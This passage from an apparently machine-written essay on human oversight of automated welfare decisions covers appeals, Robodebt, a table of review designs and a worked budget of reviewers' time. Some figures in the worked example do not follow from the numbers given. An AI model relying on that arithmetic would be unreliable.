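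An appeal may also come too late. If it takes six weeks, the office can pay the missing money afterwards but cannot return a flat that the landlord has let to someone else. The office could reduce this harm by continuing to pay until the appeal deadline has passed and by phoning people who do not reply. It could then try to recover any overpayment. No such arrangement is possible for a military strike.

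Appeals can reveal a fault in a rule, as they did in Robodebt, but the Australian government kept using income averaging on other people after losing individual cases. An office that relies on appeals should therefore be required to correct every similar case when an appeal succeeds, including the cases of people who never complained.

### Matching the design to the cases

| Design | Volume | Urgency | Reversibility |
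|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction without advice | Low | Low | Useful for serious harms if the officer has time to weigh them |
| Judgment first, with disagreements sent to a second officer | Low | Low | Suits harms that cannot be undone |
| Advice withheld on some cases | Low to moderate | Low | Suits harms that cannot be undone if staff have facts of their own |
| Selected cases sent to people | High | Low for the selected cases, any for the rest | Errors in the other cases should be reversible |
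| Random sample with planted errors | High | Any, but results come later | Cannot prevent harm in cases outside the sample |
| Cap on cases | High or growing | Low, since people have to wait | Suits harms that cannot be undone, if waiting does little damage |
| Institutional oversight | Any | Any, since approval comes before use | Most important where errors cannot be undone |
| Open automation with appeals | High | Any | Only where an appeal can restore what the person lost |

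None of the case-by-case designs suits decisions that are numerous, urgent and irreversible. The institution has to decide in advance what the system may do in such cases, or not use it for them. Often, though, an institution can change how urgent or reversible a decision is. The benefits office can make a suspension less urgent by postponing the payment run, and easier to reverse by giving notice before the money stops.

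The office can combine several designs. If the system recommends 100 suspensions a day and 10 are wrong, reviewers would need 1,500 minutes to examine them all at 15 minutes each, and another 240 to correct the 8 errors they would find. That would leave one hour for everything else. So the office caps suspensions at 80 a day and keeps paying the 20 claimants whose scores are just above the 80% threshold. This avoids about 4 wrongful suspensions and lets about 16 overpayments through, which is an even trade if a wrongful suspension is four times as bad as an overpayment. The office pays the other 920 claims automatically and records in their files that the system decided.

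| Use of the reviewers' time | Cases a day | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Examining every recommended suspension before it takes effect | 80 | 1,200 |
| Correcting the wrong ones they find | 5 | 150 |
| Deciding appeals | 5 | 150 |
| Checking a random sample of payments | 15 | 225 |
| Correcting errors found in the sample | 1 | 30 |
| Examining planted files | 3 | 45 |
| Total | | 1,800 |

About one wrongful suspension a day now gets past the reviewers, compared with about nine if they had spent the same time on 120 claims chosen at random from all 1,000. But missed overpayments rise from about 36 a day to about 55, so the office makes more errors in total than it would with random review. If each wrongful suspension counts as four missed overpayments, the harm falls from the equivalent of about 72 missed overpayments a day to about 60. If the two errors were equally bad, random review would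 be better.
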